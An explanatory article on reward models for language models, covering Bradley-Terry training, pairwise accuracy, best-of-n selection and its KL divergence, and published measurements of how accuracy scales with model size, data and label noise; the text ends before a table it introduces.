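# Reward-model size, preference accuracy and best-of-n selection

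## What do reward-model accuracy and best-of-n selection measure?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores a response to a prompt, usually with a single number meant to track how good the response is. Companies that build large language models use these scores either to train a language model to write responses that score well, or to select the highest-scoring of several responses it has written. In both cases the score substitutes for human judgment, which is slow and expensive to collect. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives helpfulness and factual accuracy as examples of qualities that a person has to check carefully. OpenAI therefore trains a model to predict the person's verdict and uses the prediction instead.

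Researchers have built reward models with as few as 3 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and as many as 175 billion. They judge these models both by how often they agree with preference labels and by how good a response they pick out of a batch. One would expect larger models to be better, but it is less obvious which of these measures should improve.

### From language model to reward model

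Almost every reward model starts out as an ordinary language model, called its base model. In a language model, a neural network turns the text so far into a long list of numbers, the hidden representation, and an output layer converts that list into a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). To make a reward model, developers replace the output layer with a scalar head, which is another list of numbers of the same length as the hidden representation. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products gives the score. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) writes this score as an inner product, r(x, y) = ⟨u, h⟩, where x is the prompt, y is the response, u is the head and h is the hidden representation.

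A reward model's head is tiny compared with its base model. Its input is the base model's hidden representation, which, according to Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, has 4,096 entries in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model and 8,192 in the 70-billion-parameter one. Nearly all of a reward model's parameters therefore come from the base model, and they encode what it learned before preference training. Two reward models of different sizes also have different base models, so it is hard to attribute a gain to size alone.

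The training data are preference pairs: two responses to the same prompt, with a label for the better one. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, for example, paid people to compare two summaries of a Reddit post. To turn scores into predictions about such labels, most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. If responses A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), then

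P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. The Bradley-Terry loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the person's choice. With a gap of 1 in favour of A, the loss is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if the person chose B. Training adjusts the parameters to lower the average loss over tens of thousands of pairs.

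The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding 100 to both doesn't change the result. A score of 3 therefore means nothing by itself, and only scores for responses to the same prompt are comparable. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores after training so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero.

### Verifiers and generative judges

Responses can be labeled individually when a problem has a checkable answer. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) had a language model write 100 solutions to each of several thousand grade-school problems and marked each solution right or wrong by its final answer. They used these labels to train a verifier, a reward model that outputs the probability p that a solution is correct. Its loss is −log p for a correct solution and −log(1 − p) for a wrong one. Because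 each label applies to a single response, a verifier's score of 0.9 can be read as an estimated 90% chance that the solution is correct, whereas a Bradley-Terry score of 0.9 is meaningful only relative to the scores of other responses. The labels are easy to produce, but Cobbe and colleagues acknowledge that some solutions reach the right number through bad reasoning and still count as correct.

A generative judge keeps its word-prediction layer and gives its verdict as text. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned language models to answer the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" and used the probability of the token "Yes" as the score. In a second version, the model first wrote a step-by-step check of the solution, and the researchers averaged the score over 32 checks. In one hand-picked example, a word problem about two streaming services that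 cost $10 each before a discount, the solution overlooked the word "each". A verifier that output only a number gave this wrong solution a score of 0.999, while the version with written checks gave it 0.0015. Developers can also prompt an off-the-shelf model for a verdict without fine-tuning it, an approach called LLM-as-a-judge.

The categories overlap, since "verifier" refers to the training label and "generative" to the form of the output. The models of Zhang and colleagues are both. Generative judges are awkward for a study of size because they can use more computation on a response by writing more about it, so a parameter count reflects only part of the computation behind a verdict.

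### Accuracy on unseen pairs

Researchers usually test a reward model on preference pairs held out from its training. Pairwise accuracy is the share of those pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher score. Razin and colleagues count a tie as half a success, so a model that gave every response the same score would have 50% accuracy, the same as random guessing. Accuracy doesn't depend on the size of the gap between the two scores, so a pair the model gets right by 0.01 counts as much as one it gets right by 5.

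Measured accuracy depends as much on the pairs being compared as on the model. Stiennon and colleagues tested one reward model of 6.7 billion parameters on several kinds of comparison. When they swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the model scored the original higher 97% of the time. On summaries of news articles, which were absent from its training, its preferences matched the human labellers' choices 66.5% of the time, but the labellers agreed with one another only 66.9% of the time on that task. Such label noise, meaning disagreement or error in the labels, limits measurable accuracy to well below 100%, and a reward model close to that limit has little room to show improvement however large it gets.

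Some newer benchmarks make the test harder by adding wrong responses. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has 1,865 prompts in six domains: factuality, precise instruction following, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several equally good answers. In the first five domains, each prompt comes with one correct response and three wrong ones. The reward model must score the correct response above all three, so chance is 25%. The sixth domain has its own scoring rule. Malik and colleagues let generative judges either choose among the four responses or rate each one separately, and report whichever method works better for that judge.

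One-of-four accuracy and pairwise accuracy are not interchangeable. If a reward model had a 0.8 probability of scoring the correct response above each of the three incorrect ones, and the comparisons were independent, it would win all three 51% of the time. In practice they are not independent, because the correct response has the same score in each comparison. Independence would put random guessing at 12.5%, when it is actually 25%. Still, a drop of twenty points or more from a pairwise benchmark to a one-of-four benchmark does not necessarily mean that anything is wrong with the reward model.

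### Picking one response out of n

In best-of-n selection, which some papers call rejection sampling or reranking, a language model called the generator independently writes n responses to the same prompt. The reward model scores each response, and the system returns only the one with the highest score. Cobbe and colleagues used n = 100 for most of their tests. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) notes that more samples raise the expected reward, with diminishing returns, but each extra sample requires another generation.

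The reward in that statement is the reward model's own score, which rises with n because the maximum of a larger batch is higher on average. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the selected response outscores a fresh sample from the same generator at most n/(n+1) of the time, which is 80% for n = 4 and 94% for n = 16. The bound holds for any scoring function. A higher score doesn't guarantee a better response, as a made-up case with four responses shows.

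| Response | True quality (0 to 10) | Reward-model score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1.4 |
| B | 5 | 1.9 |
| C | 4 | 0.2 |
| D | 1 | −1.1 |

The four responses form six pairs, and the reward model orders five of them correctly, so its pairwise accuracy is 83%. Its one mistake is to score B above A. Best-of-4 selection therefore returns B, which has a quality of 5. A random pick would average 4.75, and a perfect choice would have a quality of 9. If the reward model had misordered C and D instead, its pairwise accuracy would still be 83%, but selection would have returned A. On a one-of-four test with A as the correct response, the scores in the table would get zero, because B has the highest score.

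Best-of-n selection depends on the highest-scoring responses, whose scores tend to rise as n grows. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) treats selection as a contest between the highest-scoring correct responses and the highest-scoring wrong ones. When scores are normally distributed, wrong responses can win despite a lower average score if their scores are spread widely enough.

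### Gold and proxy reward models

Measuring the quality of the selected response requires a standard that is independent of the reward model being tested. In mathematics, this can be the answer key. For open-ended requests, the natural standard is human judgment, but a study that varies both the size of the reward model and the number of samples needs an enormous number of judgments. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used an existing reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" reward model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. The researchers used 90% of these labels to train smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. A proxy then selects among n samples, and the gold reward model's score measures the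 quality of the selected response.

This design lets researchers measure the true quality of thousands of samples using only computation. They can track that quality as selection gets stronger, including to the point of overoptimization, where the proxy's score keeps rising while the gold score stalls or falls. The design also removes label noise, because the gold reward model's preferences are always consistent. This is convenient but a little unrealistic, since Stiennon and colleagues found that even the researchers on their own project agreed with each other on only 73% of comparisons. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, the gold and proxy models also share an architecture, so the gold model's preferences may be easier for a proxy to learn than people's would be.

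### How hard is the selection?

Picking the best of 1,000 is a stronger intervention than picking the best of 4, and researchers usually express its strength as a Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Here the two distributions are the responses the generator writes and the responses that survive selection. The usual formula, with natural logarithms and a result in units called nats, is

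KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The divergence can be derived from a response's position u in a ranking by score of all the responses the generator could write, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. For an ordinary sample, every value of u is equally likely. For the best of n samples, u has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, which is highest near 1. The divergence is the average of the logarithm of this density over selected responses, which equals log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. The average of log u is −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

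The formula gives 1.8 nats for n = 16, 5.9 for n = 1,000, and about 10 for n = 60,000. Increasing n from 1,000 to 60,000 therefore adds only about four nats. The formula doesn't depend on any property of the reward model. A scoring function that ranked responses by some arbitrary feature of their spelling would give the same value, so KL measures how strongly one selects, not whether the selected responses are better.

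The formula gives an upper bound on the true divergence. Beirami and colleagues show this with a generator that has two possible responses, each with probability one half. The true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is nearly exact when the generator is unlikely to write the same response twice among the n samples, which is reasonable to assume for paragraphs of prose but not for one-word answers.

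Best-of-n selection leaves the generator's parameters unchanged and can return only responses the generator has already written. Reinforcement learning on the reward changes the parameters of the language model being trained, called the policy, in many small steps. Each step starts from the result of the last, so the policy can drift towards responses that the original model would almost never have produced. Developers often limit this drift by subtracting a KL-divergence penalty from the reward. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning requires far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a comparable effect, and they warn against using KL to compare the two methods. Selection also uses only the order of the scores, as Stiennon and colleagues note, so rescaling the scores without changing their order has no effect, whereas the size of a score matters in training. Training is not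 always the stronger method. OpenAI reports that for WebGPT, a question-answering model that browses the web, picking the best of 64 responses beat its reinforcement-learning model.

Larger reward models may be more accurate on unseen preference pairs, and they may also choose better responses from n samples, but evidence on one question does not settle the other. In their survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) caution that accuracy may not match performance in best-of-n selection. To measure how accuracy changes with size, researchers train reward models of several sizes on the same pairs and test them on the same held-out pairs. To measure selection, they give every reward model the same pool of samples, as Zhang and colleagues did with their verifiers, and check the quality of each chosen response by some other means.

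## How much accuracy did each doubling of parameters add in the first measurements?

Doubling a reward model's parameters raised its pairwise accuracy by 1.8 percentage points for summaries, 0.4 for long answers to questions and about 0.5 for an AI assistant's replies, according to three estimates that researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic published between 2020 and 2022. The base models date from the period of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, so these figures may not carry over to current models.

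### Three estimates

Stiennon and colleagues made the first measurement, on summaries of Reddit posts. They trained seven reward models, with 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. Accuracy on the validation set rose by about 1.8 points with each doubling of parameters and by about 1.1 points with each doubling of the data. The smallest and largest models are a little over six doublings apart, so the full increase in size added about 11 points, while the eightfold increase in data added about 3.

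These reward models started from language models that the team had already trained to write summaries. The researchers tried at least seven learning rates and between three and ten random seeds, then kept the version that did best on part of the validation set. They did this because the order of the training data and the random starting values of the scalar head both affected the result. With only one training run per size, chance differences between runs could therefore look like an effect of size.

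Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) found a much flatter trend in *WebGPT*. Their labellers compared pairs of paragraph-length answers with web references and spent about ten minutes on each pair. The team trained reward models of 760 million, 13 billion and 175 billion parameters on about 16,000 comparisons and kept another 5,500 for evaluation. Doubling the parameters added roughly 0.4 points of accuracy, and doubling the comparisons added about 1.8.

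Noise in the test set is unlikely to account for the gap between 0.4 and 1.8 points per doubling, although Nakano and colleagues call their parameter trend noisy. At 70% accuracy, a test on 5,500 pairs has a standard error of about 0.6 points. Over the nearly eight doublings between the smallest and largest models, that makes the slope uncertain by only about 0.1 points per doubling. The team also put less effort into tuning the two smaller sizes. If this lowered those models' accuracy, equal tuning would make the slope even flatter.

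The third estimate comes from Anthropic. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained seven sizes of reward model from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each roughly four times as large as the one before. Crowdworkers held conversations with an AI assistant and at each turn picked the more helpful of two replies. For this helpfulness data, the researchers fitted the formula

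accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(P / 10¹¹) + 0.015 log(D / 80,000),

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of comparisons. They don't state the base of the logarithm, and it makes a difference: a doubling of P adds 0.5 points with natural logarithms but only 0.2 with base 10. In another appendix, however, they write that (log 10)/400 is about 1/174, which is true only of natural logarithms, so they almost certainly used natural logarithms here as well. A doubling of parameters then adds 0.007 × 0.693 = 0.0049, or about half a point, and a doubling of data adds about one point. With 80,000 comparisons, the formula gives 65.7% for the 13-million-parameter model and 71.5% for the 52-billion one. That is a gain of about six points for 4,000 times as many parameters.

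| Source | Responses compared | Reward-model sizes | Training comparisons | Test set | Points per doubling of parameters | Points per doubling of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Summaries of Reddit posts | 160 million to 13 billion | 8,000 to 64,000 | Held-out pairs of summaries | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Nakano and colleagues | Long answers with references | 760 million to 175 billion | Up to about 16,000 | About 5,500 held-out pairs | 0.4 | 1.8 |
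| Bai and colleagues | Helpful replies in conversation | 13 million to 52 billion | Roughly 90,000 | Held-out pairs of replies | 0.5 | 1.0 |

Bai and colleagues ask whether to spend money on more comparisons or on larger models. Dividing the accuracy slope for parameters by the slope for comparisons shows how much extra data matches a doubling of model size. For summaries, doubling the parameters added as much accuracy as tripling the number of comparisons. For the assistant, it added as much as collecting about 38% more comparisons, and for WebGPT only about 17% more. The summary study alone would therefore have favoured a larger model over more labellers, and the assistant study the reverse.

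### Why the slopes differ more than fourfold

The summarization data may be part of the answer. Bai and colleagues trained their own reward models on it and found no simple trend. Accuracy changed sharply somewhere between 200 million and 13 billion parameters, almost exactly the range that Stiennon and colleagues covered. A jump within that range raises the average gain per doubling even if accuracy rises slowly on either side. But if accuracy on summaries otherwise rose half a point per doubling, as it did on the assistant data, the jump would have to account for about 8 of the 11 points.

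Bai and colleagues suggest that the break may be related to the summaries having come from a 6-billion-parameter model. This doesn't fit well with the training data that Stiennon and colleagues describe. Only about 7% of their roughly 65,000 pairs include a summary by their 6.7-billion-parameter model, and most of the other summaries came from models with 750 million or 1.3 billion parameters. The cause of the break remains unclear.

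The choice of test pairs also changes the slope, even when the reward models stay the same. Stiennon and colleagues tested their final reward models of 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters, which are 2.4 doublings apart, against individual labellers on several sets of summaries. When the 1.3-billion-parameter summarizer had written both summaries, the smaller reward model agreed with labellers 65.8% of the time and the larger one 70.8%, a gain of 2.1 points per doubling. On summaries by the 6.7-billion-parameter summarizer, the figures were 67.5% and 69.7%, a gain of 0.9 points per doubling. On news articles, the gain was 1.7 points per doubling. Most of these accuracies have standard errors of one or two points, so the slopes may differ less than they appear to, and the second digit of a slope from a single test set is not very reliable.

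A larger model can also do worse on some tests even when its average accuracy is higher. Stiennon and colleagues built several sets of summary pairs in which one summary was deliberately bad. One set compared a post's title with the same title written twice. The 1.3-billion-parameter reward model scored the single title higher 84.6% of the time, and the 6.7-billion-parameter model only 58.4%. In another set, the flaw was an irrelevant "What should I do?" at the end of a good summary. The larger model did much better on this set, scoring the clean version higher 74.5% of the time, compared with 34.3% for the smaller model.

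A later experiment gives some reason to doubt that a lack of training data explains WebGPT's flat slope. Nakano and colleagues had only a quarter as many comparisons as Stiennon and colleagues, and a large model may need more examples before its size improves its accuracy. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) trained reward models of 350 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on varying numbers of examples from four public preference datasets. On every dataset, the 7-billion-parameter models gained less from a doubling of the data than the smaller ones did. If that pattern holds generally, the gap between small and large models should narrow as the data grow, and WebGPT, with the least data, should have had the steepest slope in parameters. But the models Shen and colleagues compared differ in family as well as size, so their results are at best suggestive evidence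 against the data explanation.

Shen and colleagues also found that extra data helped more on some datasets than on others. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of safety comparisons, each doubling of the data added between 2.4 and 4.7 points on average, more than on the other three datasets. They note that Stiennon and colleagues measured gains only up to about 65,000 comparisons, whereas in a later project accuracy was still rising with 2.9 million. The formula of Bai and colleagues has no term for this kind of interaction, so it adds the same half-point per doubling of parameters however much data there is.

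The base models also differed in their earlier training. Stiennon and colleagues started their reward models from summarizers, and Nakano and colleagues started theirs from models that had learned to browse the web by imitating people. Anthropic added a separate stage that first trained the model on millions of public comparisons from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia edits. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) had tested this stage on its own in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. With 500 pairs of task-specific data, it clearly helped models above about a billion parameters but not smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs, the benefit was smaller. Models with the same architecture and range of sizes can therefore have a steeper or flatter slope depending on how their developers prepared them.

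Mixing different kinds of comparison also puts small models at a disadvantage. Bai and colleagues collected helpfulness comparisons and others in which crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful replies, and they found less regular trends when they trained on the mixture than on either kind alone. Giving the harmlessness examples ten times the weight raised the error rate on helpfulness by 7.4% for the 13-million-parameter model, but by only 1.5% for the 52-billion-parameter model. A slope from mixed data therefore partly measures how well a model can learn two conflicting objectives at once.

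### Ranked and binary preferences

Askell and colleagues tested models in the same range of sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, to learn when it is worth training on both the better and the worse response instead of only imitating the better one. For comparison with each reward model, they trained a language model to reproduce the better response and scored each response by the average log-probability of its tokens. They then checked how often each method ranked the better response first.

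How reward models compared with imitators depended on the type of task. Some preferences are ranked, meaning that one response is better than another but neither is simply correct, as with summaries. On these tasks the reward models were far more accurate than the imitators, and their advantage tended to grow with size. Other preferences are binary, such as whether a Python function passes its tests or whether an action is morally acceptable. On these tasks the two methods performed about equally well at every size. Askell and colleagues find this intuitive, since an imitator of ranked data must either be trained on only the best examples or learn to copy mediocre ones.

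This result is a reason not to apply the three slopes to verifiers, which learn a right-or-wrong label. It doesn't explain why the slopes differ from one another, because summaries, long answers and helpful replies are all ranked. In the code experiment, the researchers also had each model choose among up to 100 programs written for the same function. For some model sizes, the chance that the top-scoring program was correct did not rise steadily as the number of programs grew, which the researchers count as a failure of robustness. They add that their imitation models were unusually hard to beat because they had already seen a great deal of Python.

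### Label noise puts a ceiling on accuracy

All three slopes come from tests in which a person supplied the correct answer, and people disagree. Suppose that a fraction e of the test labels are wrong, at random, and that a reward model identifies the truly better response with probability a. The model matches the label when both are right or both are wrong, so

measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + (1 − 2e)a.

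If 25% of the labels are wrong, a reward model that is right 90% of the time scores 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 70%, and a perfect one scores 75%. Each point of real improvement raises the score by only half a point, because the model gains on the 75% of pairs with correct labels but loses on the 25% with wrong ones.

Nobody knows the true error rate, but agreement between annotators gives a rough estimate. Two people who each err independently at rate e agree with probability A = 1 − 2e(1 − e), so 1 − 2e = √(2A − 1). In the training data of Stiennon and colleagues, labellers agreed with one another 72% of the time. Nakano and colleagues report 73% agreement between labellers and 74% between researchers and labellers. Bai and colleagues chose crowdworkers for good writing rather than agreement, and Anthropic's researchers agreed with them about 63% of the time. The table applies the formula to these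 rates.

| Source | Agreement | Implied error rate | Ceiling on accuracy | Measured points per doubling | Implied real points per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | 72% | 17% | 83% | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| Nakano and colleagues | 73% | 16% | 84% | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Bai and colleagues | 63% | 25% | 75% | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The correction makes every slope steeper, but the largest is still more than four times the smallest. Summaries and WebGPT answers had nearly the same agreement rate, so label noise cannot explain why size mattered so much more for summaries.

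The correction matters more for judging how much accuracy can still improve. On these assumptions, the 71.5% that the formula gives for Anthropic's largest reward model corresponds to a real accuracy of about 92%, and further growth could add at most four points to measured accuracy. The ceiling also means that accuracy cannot keep rising by a fixed amount per doubling for long. At 1.8 points per doubling, a summarization reward model that starts at 70% would pass the 83% ceiling after eight doublings.

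The reliability of these numbers depends on whether the disagreement is random, which we can check for summaries. If errors are independent, a majority vote of three labellers should cancel many of them, and the formula predicts that agreement with the researchers would rise from 72% to 78%. Stiennon and colleagues found that it rose to 77%, so random error describes their labels quite well.

The assumption of random error describes Anthropic's labels less well. On a sample of about 320 comparisons, the largest reward model agreed more often with the crowdworkers, whose choices it had learned from, than with the researchers. If errors were random, this should happen only if the researchers were the more careless group, which seems unlikely. More probably, the crowdworkers shared some preferences that the researchers did not, and the reward model learned them. Such preferences lower the agreement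 rate between the two groups without lowering the ceiling on the model's accuracy, because a model can predict them. The true ceiling for that test may therefore be above 75%, and the 92% figure may be too high. Predicting crowdworkers' choices also differs from recognising good replies. In one example from Bai and colleagues, their reward models strongly favoured a fluent but subtly wrong account of US presidential elections over an honest "I don't know".

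Noise also varies widely between pairs. Stiennon and colleagues put agreement with their labellers at about 65% for the least proficient labellers on the hardest comparisons, and about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. The hardest comparisons were between samples from a single model trained by reinforcement learning, and the easiest were between a sample from a weaker model and a human-written summary. Reward models also do worse on close pairs. Those that Bai and colleagues trained on helpfulness data followed the Bradley-Terry curve closely, so they were right much more often when the two scores were far apart. The same reward model will therefore have high accuracy on a test set full of lopsided pairs and mediocre accuracy on close ones. Bai and colleagues dropped every comparison in which the crowdworker expressed only the weakest available preference, which removed the closest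 pairs from their data.

Better generators make the problem worse. Bai and colleagues found that accuracy fell when they kept only pairs in which both replies scored highly. They suggest this may be because good replies are harder to tell apart, because the training data contain few of them, or because two high scores tend to be close together. People also have trouble comparing good replies. When Askell and colleagues had crowdworkers compare assistants of different sizes, the workers' preference for larger models rose steadily from 197 million to 13 billion parameters and then barely changed up to 52 billion. The researchers did not believe that the two largest models were equally capable, and blamed the workers' limited training and their incentive to finish quickly. Best-of-n selection has to choose among high-scoring responses, so a reward model's average accuracy on all pairs may overstate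 how well it does there.

Errors in the training labels do much less damage than errors in the test labels. Shen and colleagues swapped the preferred and rejected responses in 30% of the training pairs and retrained. In 13 of 16 combinations of model and dataset, the reward model kept at least 90% of its original accuracy. The worst case, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on Anthropic's data, kept 79%, so size did not reliably protect against the errors. If people prefer response A with probability q, randomly swapping a fraction e of the pairs changes the probability in the training data to e + (1 − 2e)q. As long as e is below 50%, this is still above 50% whenever q is. The reward model becomes less confident, and Shen and colleagues found that its predicted probabilities moved towards 50% as they added noise. With enough data it still learns the same order, and pairwise accuracy depends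 only on the order.

Stiennon and colleagues similarly found that labels their workers gave with low confidence were less useful than the others but still worth including, and that dropping the workers with poorer agreement rates did not help. They usually collected one label per pair so they could cover more pairs, which is sensible for training a reward model but makes tests of its accuracy noisy.

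## Does size still decide accuracy in recent reward models?

Larger reward models still beat smaller ones when both share the same training data, base-model family and training recipe. When these differ, size is a poor guide to accuracy. In 2025, for example, a reward model with 8 billion parameters outscored several with 70 billion. Recent experiments also use far more data than the early ones, so they offer some evidence on whether small datasets made the early slopes flat.

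### Fifteen million pairs from question-and-answer sites

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, used votes from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer websites, to avoid paying labellers. For each question, they picked two replies with different net votes (upvotes minus downvotes) and treated the one with the higher net vote as preferred. This gave about 15 million pairs, over 200 times as many as Stiennon and colleagues had for summaries. They trained reward models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 language models with 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 72 billion parameters, using the same learning rate and batch size for each.

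The researchers measured the Bradley-Terry loss on 12 test sets throughout training, and the results depended on the kind of test. Three of the sets contain deliberately flawed responses, such as answers with an inserted factual error or well-written answers that are off topic. On these sets, all three models' loss fell as a power law in the amount of training data, so each doubling of the data cut the loss by a constant percentage.

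Six test sets have checkable answers in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and instruction following. The 1.5-billion-parameter model improved on none of them. The 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly on two, but its loss rose on harder sets such as GPQA, a collection of graduate-level science questions. Only the 72-billion-parameter model improved on all six. Wang and colleagues describe this as an ability that emerges in larger models. With only three sizes, and a tenfold gap between the upper two, we can't tell whether it appears suddenly or gradually.

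The labels in the last three sets are judgments of which response is better. They come from visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' replies; from the trained annotators of the HelpSteer2 dataset; and from GPT-4. On these sets, no model's loss fell with more data. The smallest model's results differed from the rest, but the 7-billion-parameter and 72-billion-parameter models did about equally well.

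Accuracy can improve while the loss stays flat or rises, because the loss also depends on how far apart the scores are. Suppose a reward model agrees with 65% of the labels. If the scores of the two responses always differ by 0.62, the average loss is 0.65. If they always differ by 2, the average loss is 0.83, although the accuracy is the same. A reward model that becomes more confident on noisy labels can therefore have a higher loss without making more mistakes.

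### Do style preferences explain the flat results?

Wang and colleagues suspect that style is the cause. People and AI judges often favour longer responses with more formatting, but the team's reward models depended less on length and formatting as model size and training data increased. A larger model would then disagree more often with a labeller who rewards length, even if it were a better judge of content.

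They tested this idea by predicting each label from both the gap between the reward model's scores and the difference in style between the responses. They measured style by length and by the number of lists, headings and bold passages. Because the prediction accounts for style separately, a reward model is no longer penalized if its scores don't reflect style.

With this style control, the 72-billion model did better than the 7-billion one, except on GPT-4's labels, where it remained slightly worse. Style therefore seems to explain much of the missing benefit of size, but not why more training data failed to help, since that problem remained after style control. Overconfidence doesn't explain it either, because the same procedure rescales the scores. HelpSteer2 also counts against style as the explanation, because more data had not helped there and style control barely changed the results.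 Wang and colleagues leave the question open but suspect that StackExchange voters and the test labellers disagree about other qualities too.

The training runs support the claim that the models became less dependent on style. On held-out StackExchange pairs, accuracy reached 82% very early when voters preferred the longer reply, but started at 57% and rose slowly with more data when they preferred the shorter one.

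### What a tenfold increase in size added

Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned the 7-billion and 72-billion models on three ordinary preference datasets, with and without the StackExchange training beforehand. The table gives the 72-billion model's average lead in percentage points after style control, calculated from their published pairwise accuracies.

| Fine-tuning dataset | Pairs | Lead on three subjective tests | Lead on three tests with planted flaws | Lead on eight tests with checkable answers | The same eight tests, with StackExchange training first |
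|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 7,000 | 1.9 | 3.5 | 2.4 | 5.0 |
| UltraFeedback | 100,000 | 1.2 | 4.2 | 4.1 | 5.3 |
| RLHFlow | 800,000 | 1.0 | 3.6 | 5.7 | 4.9 |

On checkable answers, the larger model's lead grew from 2.4 points with 7,000 pairs to 5.7 points with 800,000. When StackExchange training came first, the lead was about 5 points whichever dataset followed. A large base model probably knows more about mathematics and programming, but it may need a lot of preference data before that knowledge affects its scores. The three datasets also differ in quality and subject matter, so quantity may not be the only reason the lead grew. Shen and colleagues found the opposite trend with models of up to 7 billion parameters, where extra data helped the largest models least.

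Size made less difference in predicting human opinion. On the Chatbot Arena votes, the 72-billion-parameter model led the smaller one by only 1.4 to 2.0 points. The two sizes are about 3.4 doublings apart, so each doubling added 0.4 to 0.6 points, almost exactly the early gains per doubling for WebGPT and Anthropic's assistant. By comparison, the RLHFlow models gained about 1.7 points per doubling on checkable answers.

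### Choosing among 256 responses

Wang and colleagues tested selection by using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to generate 256 responses to each prompt in two benchmarks, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval. Both StackExchange-trained reward models chose from the same responses, and an AI judge rated their choices. On Arena-Hard, the 72-billion-parameter model's choices were clearly better than the 7-billion-parameter model's, with or without style control. On AlpacaEval, the larger model was ahead with a correction for length, but the two were hard to tell apart without it.

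The larger model tended to choose shorter responses. Under Arena-Hard's instructions, the judge should value concise answers, whereas AlpacaEval's judge need only pick the best output "from a human perspective". AlpacaEval's uncorrected scores rise strongly with response length. The benchmark also affects how much training seems worthwhile. The 72-billion-parameter model did best on AlpacaEval after about 600,000 training pairs, but kept improving on Arena-Hard until about 10 million.

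In a separate best-of-64 test, the gap between sizes was much larger, but the generator changed along with the reward model. With reward models fine-tuned on RLHFlow, the Arena-Hard score was 72.4 when a 7-billion-parameter reward model chose among responses from a 7-billion-parameter generator, and 90.4 when both had 72 billion parameters. Most of that 18-point gap may have come from the better generator.

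### A power law in size that did not carry over to preferences

Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, fitted a power law to size itself, though for a different task. Their method, POLAR, first trains a model to recognise whether two responses to a prompt came from the same language model. This requires no preference labels, so the researchers could produce as much training data as they wanted. They trained five models of 50 million to 1 billion parameters and found that the loss on held-out data followed

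L = 0.9 · N^(−0.0425),

where N is the number of parameters. Each doubling multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.0425), or 0.971, a reduction of 2.9%. Over the whole twentyfold range, the loss falls by 12%. The fit is very close (R² = 0.99), although five points from one family of models are not many.

The researchers then built reward models with 1.8 billion and 7 billion parameters and fine-tuned them on human rankings. If the power law held at these sizes, the larger model's loss on the original task would be about 6% lower. On preference tests, however, the two performed similarly, and the larger one was only 1.3 points ahead on science and engineering questions. The difference was clearer when Dou and colleagues used the reward models to train other language models. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, averaged 52.7 over 20 benchmarks after training with the smaller reward model and 56.3 with the larger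 one. They conclude that standard preference tests may miss some differences between reward models. It is also possible that recognising which model wrote a response has little to do with judging its quality.

Dou and colleagues also report that their 7-billion-parameter model, POLAR, beat a 72-billion-parameter WorldPM model by 5.8 points on preference tests. POLAR scores a response by comparing it with a reference response, which in these tests was the top-ranked one. The researchers tested the other reward models with and without the same reference in the prompt and reported the better result, but those models had not learned to use a reference. Best-of-n selection often has no reference, so this result may not apply there.

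### Eight billion parameters against seventy billion

The clearest case of small models beating large ones comes from the company Skywork AI. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million preference pairs from public sources and kept 26 million. Human annotators checked a small set using search engines and other tools. Language models then labelled more pairs, with similar human-checked examples in their prompts, and reward models filtered the rest. The team trained all its main reward models on the same 26 million pairs with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss.

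The table lists their scores on RewardBench 2, on the human votes in the PPE benchmark, and on the part of the RMB benchmark that tests picking the best of several responses. The last column shows the average score across seven benchmarks. The bottom two rows are an earlier Skywork reward model and a 70-billion-parameter reward model from another team.

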